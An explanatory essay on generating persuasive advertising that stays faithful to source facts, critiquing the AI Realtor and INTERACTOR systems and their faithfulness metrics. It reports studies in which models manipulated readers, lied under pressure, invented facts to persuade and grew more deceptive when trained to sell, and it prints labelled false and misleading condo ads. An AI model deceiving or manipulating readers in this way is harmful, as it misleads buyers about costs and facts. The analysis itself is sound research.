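# Grounded persuasion: generating persuasive text that stays faithful to the facts

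## What grounded persuasion means and why facts must constrain it

Grounded persuasion means writing persuasive text that makes only factual claims supported by a given record. In a housing advertisement, for example, a writer or a language model turns a seller's list of facts about a home into a paragraph that should make a buyer want to visit. The paragraph can praise the home, begin with its best features and leave things out, but it cannot claim a bedroom that the home doesn't have. In *AI Realtor*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the term for persuasive content that stays faithful in its factual details, and they built a language-model system of the same name that writes such advertisements from listing data.

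In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) treat persuasion broadly, as influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The ability to resist separates persuasion from coercion, which works through threats and other incentives too strong to refuse.

### The record and the world

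A listing record consists of attributes, which are checkable properties such as floor area or price. Advertisements mostly describe features, the more abstract selling points, such as "bright" or "convenient", that a writer infers from attributes. Wu and colleagues score each feature from 0 to 1 by how strongly a home's attributes support it. Floor area can be checked with a tape measure, but no comparable test establishes that a home is "bright", although a high floor and southern exposure make it more likely.

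A text is faithful if it agrees with the record it was written from. A claim is accurate if it agrees with the world, whether or not the record contains it. Faithful text is usually accurate too, but not always. If the seller measured badly and the record lists 876 square feet for a home that has 820, an advertisement that repeats the record's figure is faithful but inaccurate. If the writer knows the street and mentions the grocery shop next door, which exists but isn't in the record, that sentence is accurate but unfaithful.

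Researchers encountered this distinction while studying automatic summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark every unsupported phrase in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called a phrase an intrinsic hallucination if it misrepresented something in the article, and an extrinsic one if it added something new. One model, summarising an article about the London mayoral race, correctly added the year 2016, which the article never gave. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they improved the summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic additions in their sample were wrong. That rate applies to the models of 2020, but the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still sorts hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness.

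Whether a claim counts as a hallucination depends on what the judge checks it against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and then, when a user asks where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. The answer is true of the world but contradicts the passage. They propose choosing the reference in advance, along with a rule for conflicts between sources, and then marking each claim true, false or unknown. For a listing, the reference is the record, so a gas fireplace that the record never mentions is marked unknown. Liu and colleagues do not automatically count unknown claims as hallucinations, while Maynez and colleagues count anything the source does not support. Advertising needs the stricter rule, because a buyer who reads about a fireplace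 will expect to find one.

"Hallucination" has been used for all of these errors, but it is more useful when it means only a claim that a model produces without support and without recognising that the support is missing. Fabrication is broader and covers any factual claim that the available evidence does not contain, whether or not the model recognises this. Misrepresentation is a distorted report of something the evidence does contain.

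### One condo, four descriptions

One example from Wu and colleagues is a condominium in Chicago. Its attributes include one bedroom, 876 square feet, a price of $297,500, construction in 1998 and a monthly fee of $389. Here are four ways to advertise it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | One-bedroom condo, 876 square feet, built in 1998. Price $297,500. Monthly fee $389. |
| Persuasive and grounded | A full 876 square feet, and only one bedroom to take out of it. This 1998 condo gives you room to live in as well as sleep in, for $297,500. That is under $340 a square foot. The monthly fee is $389. |
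| False | Two-bedroom condo, 876 square feet, fully renovated in 2022, for $297,500. Monthly fee only $289. |
| Literally true but misleading | Tired of a rent bill every month? Pay $297,500 and this one-bedroom, 876-square-foot condo, built in 1998, is yours. No rent, no landlord. |

The grounded version gives a price per square foot, which is not in the record but can be calculated from the price and floor area. A claim that follows from the record is still faithful to it. "Room to live in" is a feature, and the floor area and single bedroom give it some support. A buyer who finds the place cramped will at least have known its size beforehand.

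The false version contains two kinds of error. The second bedroom and the $289 fee misrepresent recorded attributes. The renovation is a fabrication, though it might be true, since the record neither confirms nor contradicts it.

Every statement in the misleading version is consistent with the record. Owners do not pay rent, but the opening question suggests that monthly bills will stop, when the owner of this condo will pay $389 a month, or $4,668 a year.

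Real advertising copy is messier than any of the four. AI Realtor's description of this condo calls the 876 square feet "expansive" and the fee "manageable". Both words are flattering, but they describe recorded numbers. The description also claims "strong investment potential", which is closer to a prediction about money, and none of the five attributes supports it.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

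El-Sayed and colleagues classify persuasion by its method. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instills a false belief. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence on exercise and shame the client's body in the same conversation.

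They also distinguish between the harm done by the process of persuasion and the harm done by its outcome. On their account, manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when the person ends up better off. Rational persuasion does not, though it can still end badly. For example, someone might follow good advice and give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

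Grounding overlaps with rational persuasion but doesn't guarantee it, since a seller can frighten a buyer using only recorded facts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured manipulative cues in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert persuasive goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. In conversations about public policy, 8.8% of its replies still contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 30.3% when it was explicitly told to use such cues. A language model did the counting, so the exact rates deserve some caution. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group and appeals to guilt. On public policy, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between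 the two conditions.

### Honesty and truthfulness

People tend to call an accurate advertisement "honest", but honesty concerns the speaker's beliefs. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define the terms by what must hold for every statement S that a system makes:

- A truthful system states S only if S is true.
- An honest system states S only if it believes S.

A system is faithful if it states S only when the record supports S, truthful if it states S only when S is true, and honest if it states S only when it believes S. A system that copies the wrong floor area from its record, and has no other information, is honest and faithful but not truthful.

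Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard because it doesn't require anyone to settle what a machine believes, and because a developer gains nothing by building a system that sincerely believes convenient falsehoods. Since perfect truthfulness is out of reach, they propose a ban on "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. That test would excuse a system for copying a wrong floor area from a record with no warning signs, but not for turning one bedroom into two.

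Honesty still matters, because a model that knows the facts may not report them. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 models neutral questions to find out what each would normally answer, then put the same models under pressure to state something else. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Newer models have replaced all of these, and the correlations may not carry over, but it is probably still true that a better-informed model is not automatically a more honest one. MASK tests only for outright false statements, so it would not count the "no rent" advertisement as a lie.

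### Why the constraint is needed

Wu and colleagues model home sales using information economics. The seller knows the home's features, while the buyer starts from an average over the homes that might be on the market. In their model, marketing moves the buyer's belief from that average towards the real features, with the goal of making the home more attractive. Moving the belief towards the truth serves that goal only if the home is better than the buyer expected. If it is worse, the seller does better by leaving the buyer's belief alone or pushing it further from the truth, so something other than the sales motive has to prevent this.

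Buyers also can't easily check an advertisement's claims. They can count bedrooms during a viewing, but the advertisement has its effect earlier, when they decide which homes to view. And a viewing doesn't reveal the monthly fee. The $289 in the false version understates that fee by $100 a month, or $12,000 over ten years. People buy homes too rarely to learn much from being misled once. Sellers also have legal duties about what they claim, but the argument so far doesn't depend on them.

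Automation makes this worse because one system could tailor what it says to each of millions of people. A printed advertisement shows every reader the same words, so an expert who spots a falsehood can warn the rest. Evans and colleagues point out that a conversational system could give accurate information to people who know the subject and false information to those who don't, so the people able to expose a falsehood would never see it.

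Early evidence suggests that letting a model make things up can make its writing more persuasive. In April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The study's 3,832 participants rated their agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale, read an argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. The 56 claims covered 28 topics on which people had not yet formed firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments under four prompts. One asked for logical reasoning, another for an expert's mix of rhetorical techniques, and a third for a compelling case. The fourth let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources, and it was the most persuasive overall.

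This result is limited and dates from the period of Claude 3 Opus. Each participant read a single argument and reported any change of opinion, and none made a purchase. Most people's opinions moved by one point or not at all. The control condition is most relevant to home buyers. When Durmus and colleagues showed people arguments against facts such as the freezing point of water, opinions hardly changed. Prior knowledge seems to protect readers against invented evidence, but a buyer lacks prior knowledge of the particular home being sold.

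Later studies had similar findings. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the most persuasive models were also the least accurate in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that training models to sell more in simulated markets increased deceptive marketing. Truthful advertisements can still compete, since participants in the experiment by Wu and colleagues preferred AI Realtor's descriptions to those of professional realtors. But the evidence gives reason to doubt that competition for buyers alone will keep the text truthful.

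### Doesn't all advertising select and flatter?

Wu and colleagues say that copywriting communicates product information "often selectively". Even the plain version of the condo advertisement leaves out the floor, the neighbours and the view. A rule against selection would forbid every description shorter than the building's full file. Forbidding flattery would also exclude "room to live in", which does no harm to a reader who can see the number 876.

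The grounding constraint is narrower than either. It forbids false or unsupported factual claims but lets the writer choose which supported facts to include and present them warmly. There is a strong case that it should also forbid misleading selection. A buyer who believes the false version expects to pay $100 a month too little, but one who reads the "no rent" version may expect to pay nothing, and would then be further from the truth despite reading only true sentences. Philosophers and psychologists call misleading people with true statements paltering. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the persuasion mechanisms that carry some inherent risk of harm, but rank it below outright deception.

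The main objection to the broader constraint is that it is hard to enforce. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements, but they decline to base a standard on this because it is too vague to apply consistently. A checker can compare "two bedrooms" with a record, but to reject "No rent, no landlord" it would have to estimate what a typical reader infers. Readers differ, and someone who has owned a condo before will look for the fee straight away. A system that enforces only the narrow constraint will therefore block the false claim of a second bedroom but allow the misleading rent advertisement.

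## Choosing which true features to mention

A writer who avoids false claims still has to choose which true features to mention. An advertisement for the Chicago condo could truthfully open with its size, its price or its closets, but some true sentences are much better than others at making a buyer want to visit.

Wu and colleagues first posted the design of AI Realtor in February 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The system chooses which of a home's features to mention by scoring possible selling points. Its grounding module predicts the features that the home's attributes support, its personalization module adjusts the selection for a particular buyer, and its marketing module looks for features that stand out among similar homes. OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini then writes the paragraph.

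### What the buyer already expects

In the model behind the system, a home is a list of attributes, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as one bedroom and 876 square feet. A function π converts the attributes into feature scores, s = π(x), each between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues define a score as the "intensity or likelihood" of a feature, but those are different things. A score of 0.6 for brightness could mean a moderately bright home or a 60% chance of a bright one. (The trained system turns out to measure neither.)

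The buyer, who doesn't know x, starts from the market average. If μ is the probability distribution of homes that might be for sale, that average is:

s̄(μ) = ∫ s(x) dμ(x)

The advertisement should move the buyer's belief from s̄(μ) towards s(x), at least for the features where the home beats the average.

Suppose a buyer thinks that a quarter of the condos in their price range have excellent storage (a score of 0.9) and that the rest have almost none (0.1). They therefore expect a score of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If this condo scores 0.9, a sentence about its closets could change their belief a lot. If they expect 0.8 for parking and the condo scores 0.8, a sentence about parking would be true but wouldn't change their belief. If they expect 0.5 for natural light and the condo scores 0.2, the seller will prefer not to mention it.

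Wu and colleagues use this economics to motivate their system, and they don't claim that the system finds the best advertisement. To calculate the best one, they would need to know how much each buyer values each feature and how buyers revise their beliefs, and they have no formula for either. They do write down an objective, which is to pick the description consistent with x that the buyer would value most, but they call it a "design abstraction". In practice, they give GPT-4o a list of features and some instructions and rely on it to write something persuasive.

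Wu and colleagues also depart from the formal theory, Bayesian persuasion, in how they use the scores. In that theory, a seller mentions a feature with a probability equal to its score. Sellers would call a home that scores 0.6 for brightness "bright" six times out of ten, and the word would keep its meaning because buyers know how freely sellers use it. AI Realtor always treats a feature as worth mentioning if its score is high enough. Wu and colleagues argue that this is harmless because their output is too small a share of property advertising to change what buyers understand by "bright". That is reasonable for an experiment with about 1,000 listings, but it would not be if a large property website wrote all its listings this way, because "bright" would then come to mean only that a home had passed the cut-off.

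### Learning from what realtors write

Property databases record floor area but not whether a home is "convenient", so Wu and colleagues took the features from what realtors had already written. They used about 50,000 listings that appeared on the property website Zillow in April 2024, covering the 30 most populous American cities.

Mixtral, an open-weight language model, extracted attractive keywords from each human-written description. A second prompt removed numbers, adjectives and other modifiers, so that "newly renovated kitchen" became "kitchen". This produced 112,688 keywords, which the researchers cut to 1,114 by merging synonyms and dropping any that appeared in fewer than 50 descriptions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then sorted these into a hierarchy, 100 at a time, whereas GPT-4o tended to put most of them under "others" or "misc". The published hierarchy has roughly 40 groups,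 including Flooring, Lighting, Parking and Amenities. The grouping is imperfect. For example, "flooded" is next to "fixer" in a group for home improvements, although property listings usually use the word to describe rooms full of natural light.

Three people then reviewed 636 samples to check Mixtral's judgments of which features a description mentioned. Wu and colleagues report that the reviewers agreed with Mixtral about 60% of the time, similar to how often they agreed with each other. Their main text gives this as the overall rate, but the appendix says it applies only to ambiguous or subjective features, such as aesthetics, and that the reviewers mostly agreed with the model about the rest. The appendix is probably right, since 60% would be very low agreement on whether a description mentions something as concrete as parking. In a separate check on 200 listings, three annotators reviewed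 feature labels from GPT-4o, with an agreement score of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

With the features settled, a language model read the human descriptions and answered yes or no to whether each one mentioned each feature. The researchers kept only listings with a high ratio of likes to views, on the theory that these had better descriptions. They then trained a small neural network to predict the answers from the attributes alone. The method is fairly simple:

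1. Turn each attribute into a sentence, such as "The attribute bedrooms is 1."
2. Convert each sentence into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings.
3. Average the lists and feed the result into the network, which outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every feature.

On listings held back from training, the network was right 69.39% of the time and had an F1 score of 67.43%. F1 combines precision (how many of the features it predicted were correct) with recall (how many of the correct features it found). The best alternatives, which included prompting a language model, scored about 59%. Wu and colleagues at one point compare that 59% with the network's 69.4% accuracy, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by one of the system's two lead authors, lists it as an F1 score, so the improvement is about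 8 points rather than 10. The fair comparison for the network's accuracy is the 54.2% achieved by always guessing the more common answer for each feature.

A feature counts as "marketable" if its score is at least 0.5. Wu and colleagues chose that threshold by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the one with the best F1 on a set of human-labelled examples. This is standard practice in machine learning, but F1 gives no extra weight to avoiding false claims, which are much worse than omissions in a grounded advertisement. Wrongly claiming that an apartment has natural light, for example, could send somebody across town to see a dark one. Taking this into account would probably lead to a higher threshold.

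### How much support does "bright" have?

The network is right about 78% of the time on concrete features, such as room configuration, and about 61% of the time on subjective ones, such as ambiance and lifestyle appeal. Wu and colleagues don't give a separate figure for brightness, but their hierarchy puts Lighting under "Comfort and Ambiance", so 61% is a reasonable guess.

If half of 100 homes have human-written descriptions that mention the light, and the network is right 61% of the time on each half, it will give a passing score to about 50 homes. About 20 of those will have human-written descriptions that don't mention light.

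That isn't the same as 20 false advertisements, because the network learned to predict what realtors wrote, and nobody checked their descriptions against the apartments. A realtor may have left out a bright apartment's light to write about the kitchen, or called a gloomy apartment "sun-drenched". Wu and colleagues similarly defend their accuracy figure by arguing that realtors' choices are partly random, so no method could predict them perfectly.

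This is a good defence of the network as a predictor of what realtors mention, but it doesn't support the claim that a high score makes a feature credible. A score of 0.6 for Lighting means roughly that realtors selling homes with these attributes mention the light about 60% of the time. If realtors exaggerate about a certain kind of home, the network will learn to reproduce the exaggeration. The real error rate for "bright" could be higher or lower than 39%, and we can't tell which from the published tests.

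*A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* (2025) describes a model that predicts a product's attributes from its photograph and then writes a listing based on them. The paper measures hallucination by comparing the text with the predicted attributes, and it acknowledges that the text can match those predictions even when they are wrong. An AI Realtor description can likewise match its feature list and still be false if the list contains errors.

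The keyword-cleaning step removed adjectives such as "bright", so a high Lighting score means only that the light is worth mentioning. GPT-4o then supplies the adjective. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) tested model-written descriptions using 800 listings in four American cities and found that the tone was highly positive whether the prompt contained a little information or a lot. An enthusiastic adjective is therefore poor evidence that the model was given facts to support it.

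The support is sometimes better than the score indicates, because GPT-4o also receives the home's recorded attributes. These include Zillow's "home insights", short phrases such as "Lake views" and "Open floor plan". If one of those phrases mentions natural light, the model has more direct evidence than a prediction. But the phrases can themselves be sales copy, so text that is faithful to the record may be repeating someone else's advertisement. Wu and colleagues' examples include "Gorgeous hardwood floors" and "Tons of cabinet space". Two versions of their system, writing separately about the Chicago condo, both called its bedroom suite "huge" and its granite countertops "eye-catching", so those words were probably already in the data.

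The simplest remedy is to put the attribute next to the feature. A buyer can judge "bright, on the twelfth floor and facing south" for themselves, but has to take "bright" alone on trust. A writer who can't find a supporting attribute should probably drop the adjective.

### Lowering the bar for what a buyer wants

The personalization module starts with a questionnaire. Buyers rate the importance of five general concerns (price, location, home features and amenities, size, and investment value) from 1 to 5, and set a price range and a number of bedrooms. They then rate five listings and explain their ratings. A language model acting as a realtor uses these answers to infer which features the buyer might care about, and the buyer rates each one from 1 to 5. A property website could instead estimate these preferences from browsing history.

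The system combines the buyer's ratings with the feature scores. Feature j makes the list if

s_j(x) + c(r_j − r₀) ≥ α

where r_j is the buyer's rating, r₀ is a baseline rating, c sets the strength of personalization and α is the threshold.

A home that scores 0.35 for brightness falls below the 0.5 threshold. If c is 0.1 and the buyer rates brightness two points above the baseline, the total is 0.35 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.55, so brightness now qualifies to be mentioned. The buyer's interest has lowered the score that brightness needs from 0.5 to 0.3, although the home is no brighter.

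The value of c in that example is illustrative. In their experiment, Wu and colleagues used c = 0.01 and r₀ = 2, which makes the effect ten times smaller. The table shows the score a feature would need under each setting with a threshold of 0.5.

| Buyer's rating | Score needed if c = 0.1 | Score needed if c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
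| 5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

With c = 0.01, even the strongest buyer preference lowers the threshold by only 0.03, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 would be a decent safeguard and would keep out a feature with a score of 0.35. For this step, however, the researchers set α at whatever value let through the ten highest totals. A home with only six well-supported features would still get a list of ten, including four with weaker support. Wu and colleagues describe the selected features as "marketable and preferred by the buyer", which suggests that the 0.5 minimum still applied, but that minimum is missing from their formula for personalized features, although it is in the one for surprising features.

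They didn't test how sensitive the results were to these settings, because each new setting would have required another experiment with human participants. A simple fix would be to apply the 0.5 minimum first and use the buyer's ratings only to rank the features that pass. The buyer's preferences would then affect which features the text emphasizes, but not how much evidence each one needs. There is even a case for requiring stronger evidence for the features a buyer cares about most, since a buyer who rates brightness 5 out of 5 has the most to lose from a false claim about it.

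Besides the ratings, the prompt includes a written description of the buyer's general preferences, and this caused an odder failure. For a three-bedroom condo in Chicago's Bronzeville neighbourhood, AI Realtor wrote that the home was "perfectly situated for a single mother seeking convenience and safety" and praised the community's "top-tier safety". The participant preferred a description by plain GPT-4o because it "gets to the point faster", and Wu and colleagues present the case as an example of a taste for shorter text.

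The text has more serious problems than its length. The mention of a single mother almost certainly came from the buyer's profile, since being a single mother is not an attribute of a condo. The safety claim may well have come from there too, because the data columns that Wu and colleagues list include school ratings but no measure of crime. If so, the system presented the buyer's wish for a safe neighbourhood as a fact about this one.

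Safety also comes up when Wu and colleagues compare descriptions of cheap and expensive homes. The description of a $110,000 condo mentions a gated courtyard and "proactive security measures", while the description of a $1,875,000 house emphasizes its "cascading expanses of glass". Wu and colleagues think the system adapted its tone to the price. That may be right, but each description also reflected the preferences of the participant who read it, and people shopping for a $110,000 condo may have asked about safety more often.

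### Finding what is rare nearby

The marketing module comes closest to the economic model, because it compares a home with others on the market. Wu and colleagues drew on marketing research that found people enjoy surprising features and remember them better. They call a feature surprising if it passes the 0.5 threshold and ranks near the top among comparable homes.

The comparison uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant records and adds them to a language model's prompt. The program compares each home with four groups of listings: those in the same neighbourhood, those in the same zip code, those in the same city, and the ten with the most similar features. It ranks the home's features within each group. Any feature in the top 30% of at least one group goes into the prompt, with an instruction to highlight it as a "surprise factor".

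The Chicago condo is the best example in favor of this module. Two versions of the system described its walk-through closet and extra storage. In one version they "cater to all your organizational needs". In the other they are "a rarity in similarly priced listings", and the participant who preferred that version wrote that this detail made the property stand out. The comparison gives buyers information they couldn't get from one listing. In the model's terms, it points to a feature where the home exceeds the buyer's expectation. But the same participant also praised the version's evocative language and sense of space, and mentioned both before the rarity, so the comparison doesn't fully explain the preference.

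This test doesn't show that the storage was rare. Three homes in any group of ten will be in the top 30%, and a feature qualifies if it reaches the top 30% of at least one of four groups. If the groups were independent, a typical feature would qualify 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The groups overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it must be at least 30%. It would be fair to describe a feature that passes as "better than most similar listings", but the test doesn't justify calling it "a rarity".

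Language models also tend to call features "rare" without evidence. Plain GPT-4o, given no comparison data, advertised a house in Fuller Park with a "rare, close-to-an-Olympic-sized swimming pool bonus". Another description of the same house suggests that the pool belonged to a nearby park.

In the module's best-known failure, AI Realtor described a $490,000 loft in West Town as "among the top 2% for amenities in Chicago". A participant responded, "What does that even mean. That is nonsense." Wu and colleagues conclude that precision trades off against clarity.

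The participant's objection was stronger than that, because clearer wording wouldn't fix the claim. "Amenities" is one of the 40 or so groups in the feature hierarchy, and it covers everything from saunas and putting greens to trash. The researchers' formula ranks homes by their feature scores, which predict what a realtor would write. So "top 2% for amenities" seems to mean that realtors would be more likely to mention amenities for this home than for 98% of the others in Chicago. That is the neural network's prediction, and it doesn't establish that the loft has more or better amenities than other homes. The record contains no ranking of homes by the amenities they actually have.

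A grounded comparison would count something in the record. "Only two of the ten most similar listings have a private roof terrace" would be surprising, easy to understand and checkable, assuming the records supported it.

Readers don't always object to these statistics. In another case, AI Realtor advertised a $179,900 house with "exceptional flooring, ranking among the top 2% in the area", but the only flooring it mentioned after that was new carpet. The participant preferred AI Realtor's version and called it "a bit more descriptive without going overboard". That should worry the designers more than the complaint about the loft, because the reader liked an advertisement that contained a meaningless number.

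Wu and colleagues also make the marketing module responsible for factual accuracy, which it handles mainly by giving GPT-4o the recorded facts. Neither published writing prompt includes an instruction to leave out unsupported claims, and no later step rejects a bad draft. The researchers checked the finished descriptions only when evaluating the system, and found that they mostly agreed with the listing data.

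### Rewriting the draft

Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o since these tests. They would write better paragraphs and might copy the facts more reliably, but they wouldn't fix the scoring. A better model given "top 2% for amenities" would still be working from a misleading number. Better models aren't automatically accurate, either. Zhang, Xin and colleagues, who built a dataset of telesales conversations, describe strict factual faithfulness in that setting as a significant challenge even for state-of-the-art systems.

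A newer design does much of the selection after the first draft. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Baidu, the Chinese search company, that writes the short descriptions under search advertisements. Its rule for selling points is stricter than AI Realtor's. Every detail about the product must follow from the advertiser's landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks the ad. Calling something "bright" would need support on that page, even if the feature were likely and other sellers often used the word.

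INTERACTOR usually begins by searching the web for general knowledge about the user's question, and then writes a draft. One judge model checks whether the draft uses relevant knowledge, and a second checks it against the landing page. Each returns a pass or a fail with a written explanation, and the writing model uses the explanations to revise.

Wei and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of descriptions that passed the landing-page check, with a different language model as the judge.

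| System | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with written rules and examples | 0.564 |
| Baidu's previous system, which wrote a single draft | 0.726 |
| INTERACTOR, next-to-last step | 0.798 |
| INTERACTOR, final text | 0.872 |
| INTERACTOR trained without written explanations | 0.706 |

The improvement seems to come from the explanations. When Wei and colleagues trained a version that received only passes and fails, it did slightly worse than the old system that never revised. Replacing attractive but unsupported claims with supported ones barely reduced the predicted click rate, which fell from 12.5% at the next-to-last step to 12.4% for the final text.

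These scores should be read with caution because the system was trained using a judge with the same instructions as the judge that scored it. Agreement between the training judge and human annotators was above 0.8 on 200 examples, which is good but leaves room for shared mistakes. Even if the scores are accurate, about one description in eight failed. Baidu runs a separate filter before anything goes live. The system has served more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026.

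Wei and colleagues illustrate the process with an advertisement for electric pianos. The first draft promised free shipping. The judge objected that the advertiser's information didn't mention it, and the revised version offered door-to-door delivery instead, which the landing page supports. Both versions also promised a limited-time discount, which appears in neither the landing-page text that Wei and colleagues print nor the judge's feedback.

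## Checking persuasive text against the record

A checker that judges each claim separately is less likely to miss a detail, such as the limited-time discount in Baidu's piano advertisement, than one that gives a single verdict on the whole text. It can also measure how much of the text is supported.

### Splitting a text into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out the standard method in *FActScore*. A model first splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then looks up each statement in a chosen source and marks it as supported or not. The score for a text y is the share of its claims that have support:

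f(y) = (1/|A_y|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A_y

A_y is the set of claims in the text, C is the source, and the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average of f over the prompts it answers.

The false advertisement for the Chicago condo makes five claims: two bedrooms, 876 square feet, a full renovation in 2022, a price of $297,500 and a monthly fee of $289. The record supports only the floor area and the price, so the text scores 2/5, or 0.4.

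Min and colleagues point out that this measures precision, not recall, so a model can raise its score by saying less. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three further assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim counts equally, and the information in the source does not conflict or overlap. These assumptions are hard to meet in advertising, where people can argue about whether a home is "bright", a second bedroom matters far more than a breakfast island, and a property record can contain both "876 square feet" and a seller's opinion that the bedroom is huge.

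### The hard and soft scores

Wu and colleagues cite *FActScore* as their model, but they check AI Realtor in the opposite direction, starting from the listing instead of the text. They take a few of the listing's attributes and check whether the text mentions each one and describes it accurately. They don't count claims that match none of those attributes.

They check two sets of attributes, chosen using an earlier survey of what users cared about. The hard attributes are price, floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms, which the text must state exactly. The soft attributes are the address and Zillow's "home insights", which it only has to get roughly right. If supp(L, X) is the set of attributes in X that description L mentions, the scores are:

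Faithful_hard(L) = Σ eval_hard(L, x) / |supp(L, X_hard)|

Faithful_soft(L) = Σ (eval_soft(L, x) / 10) / |supp(L, X_soft)|

Each sum covers the attributes mentioned in the description. GPT-4o reads the description and fills in a form, noting whether each attribute appears and with what value. The hard evaluation is 1 if the value matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. For the soft evaluation, a second prompt asks GPT-4o to rate the match from 0 to 10.

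AI Realtor's description of the Chicago condo gives the price, the floor area, one bedroom and one bathroom, so its hard score is 4/4, or 1.0. The description also includes the full address, which should earn 10 out of 10. If GPT-4o gave its home insights 8 out of 10 (an invented mark), the soft score would be (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.

The four short versions of the advertisement mention neither the address nor any home insights, so their soft score would be 0/0, which is undefined. The table compares their hard scores with the share of all their claims that the record supports. The count of claims, done by hand, leaves out opinions such as "room to live in" and accepts that an owner pays no rent.

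| Version | Hard score | Share of all claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3/3 = 1.0 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| Persuasive and grounded | 3/3 = 1.0 | 6/6 = 1.0 |
| False | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Literally true but misleading | 3/3 = 1.0 | 6/6 = 1.0 |

The false version loses points on the hard score only for claiming a second bedroom. If the writer changed "two-bedroom" back to "one-bedroom", the advertisement would score a perfect 1.0 despite its invented renovation and understated fee. Neither method catches the "no rent" version, because every statement in it is true.

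### Is "nearly 2,000 (1,828) sqft" an error?

Wu and colleagues report that AI Realtor's descriptions were more faithful than those of human realtors on hard attributes and about equally faithful on soft ones. Three graduate students repeated GPT-4o's checks by hand. Their ranking of the systems largely matched GPT-4o's on hard attributes but differed on soft ones.

When the researchers looked into why the realtors did worse on hard attributes, they found vague wording. Their example is a home with four bedrooms and 3.5 bathrooms that "offers nearly 2,000 ( 1,828) sqft of living space". The form takes only one floor area. If GPT-4o enters 1,828, the sentence scores 3/3. If it enters 2,000, the sentence scores 2/3, the same score as an advertisement that invents a bedroom.

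Wu and colleagues call it debatable whether describing 1,828 as "nearly 2,000" is a hallucination, and they mention that some buyers complained about such language. The phrase is puffed up but not false, and a buyer who also reads the exact figure knows the size of the home. Without that figure, the phrase would be a real problem, because 2,000 is about 9% too high and a reader can't tell from "nearly" how much to subtract.

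The result on hard attributes is good evidence that AI Realtor copies numbers exactly. It is weaker evidence that realtors make more false claims, because the score treats a generous rounding the same as an invented bedroom. A version of the model fine-tuned on human-written descriptions also scored lower than AI Realtor on hard attributes, as the realtors did. Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made it less likely to copy from its prompt.

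The result for soft attributes deserves less weight because the students agreed less on them (an agreement score of 0.58) than on hard attributes (0.74), and because the marking instructions are lenient. Under these instructions, GPT-4o should count an address as a good match if the city and state are right, and home insights as a good match if the text correctly identifies a significant part of the recorded ones. An advertisement could therefore list most of the true selling points, add lake views that don't exist, and still get a high mark.

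The students also rated how trustworthy each description felt. Wu and colleagues report that the human-written descriptions scored lowest but that AI Realtor's were comparable, so the gap was presumably small.

### What a score of 1.0 leaves out

The denominator includes only the listed attributes that a description mentions, so omissions don't lower the score, even when they mislead. "This condo costs $297,500" would score 1.0, as would a full paragraph with all four hard attributes correct.

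One of the researchers' examples shows the effect. For a $310,000 condo in Lincoln Park, AI Realtor's description gave the price and the one bedroom, while the human realtor's gave one bedroom and one bathroom. Assuming those details are right, both texts score 2/2. A participant complained that one description left out the size and other important facts, and Wu and colleagues present this as a failing of the human text, but AI Realtor's text doesn't give the size either. Dividing by all four hard attributes would give each description a score of 0.5.

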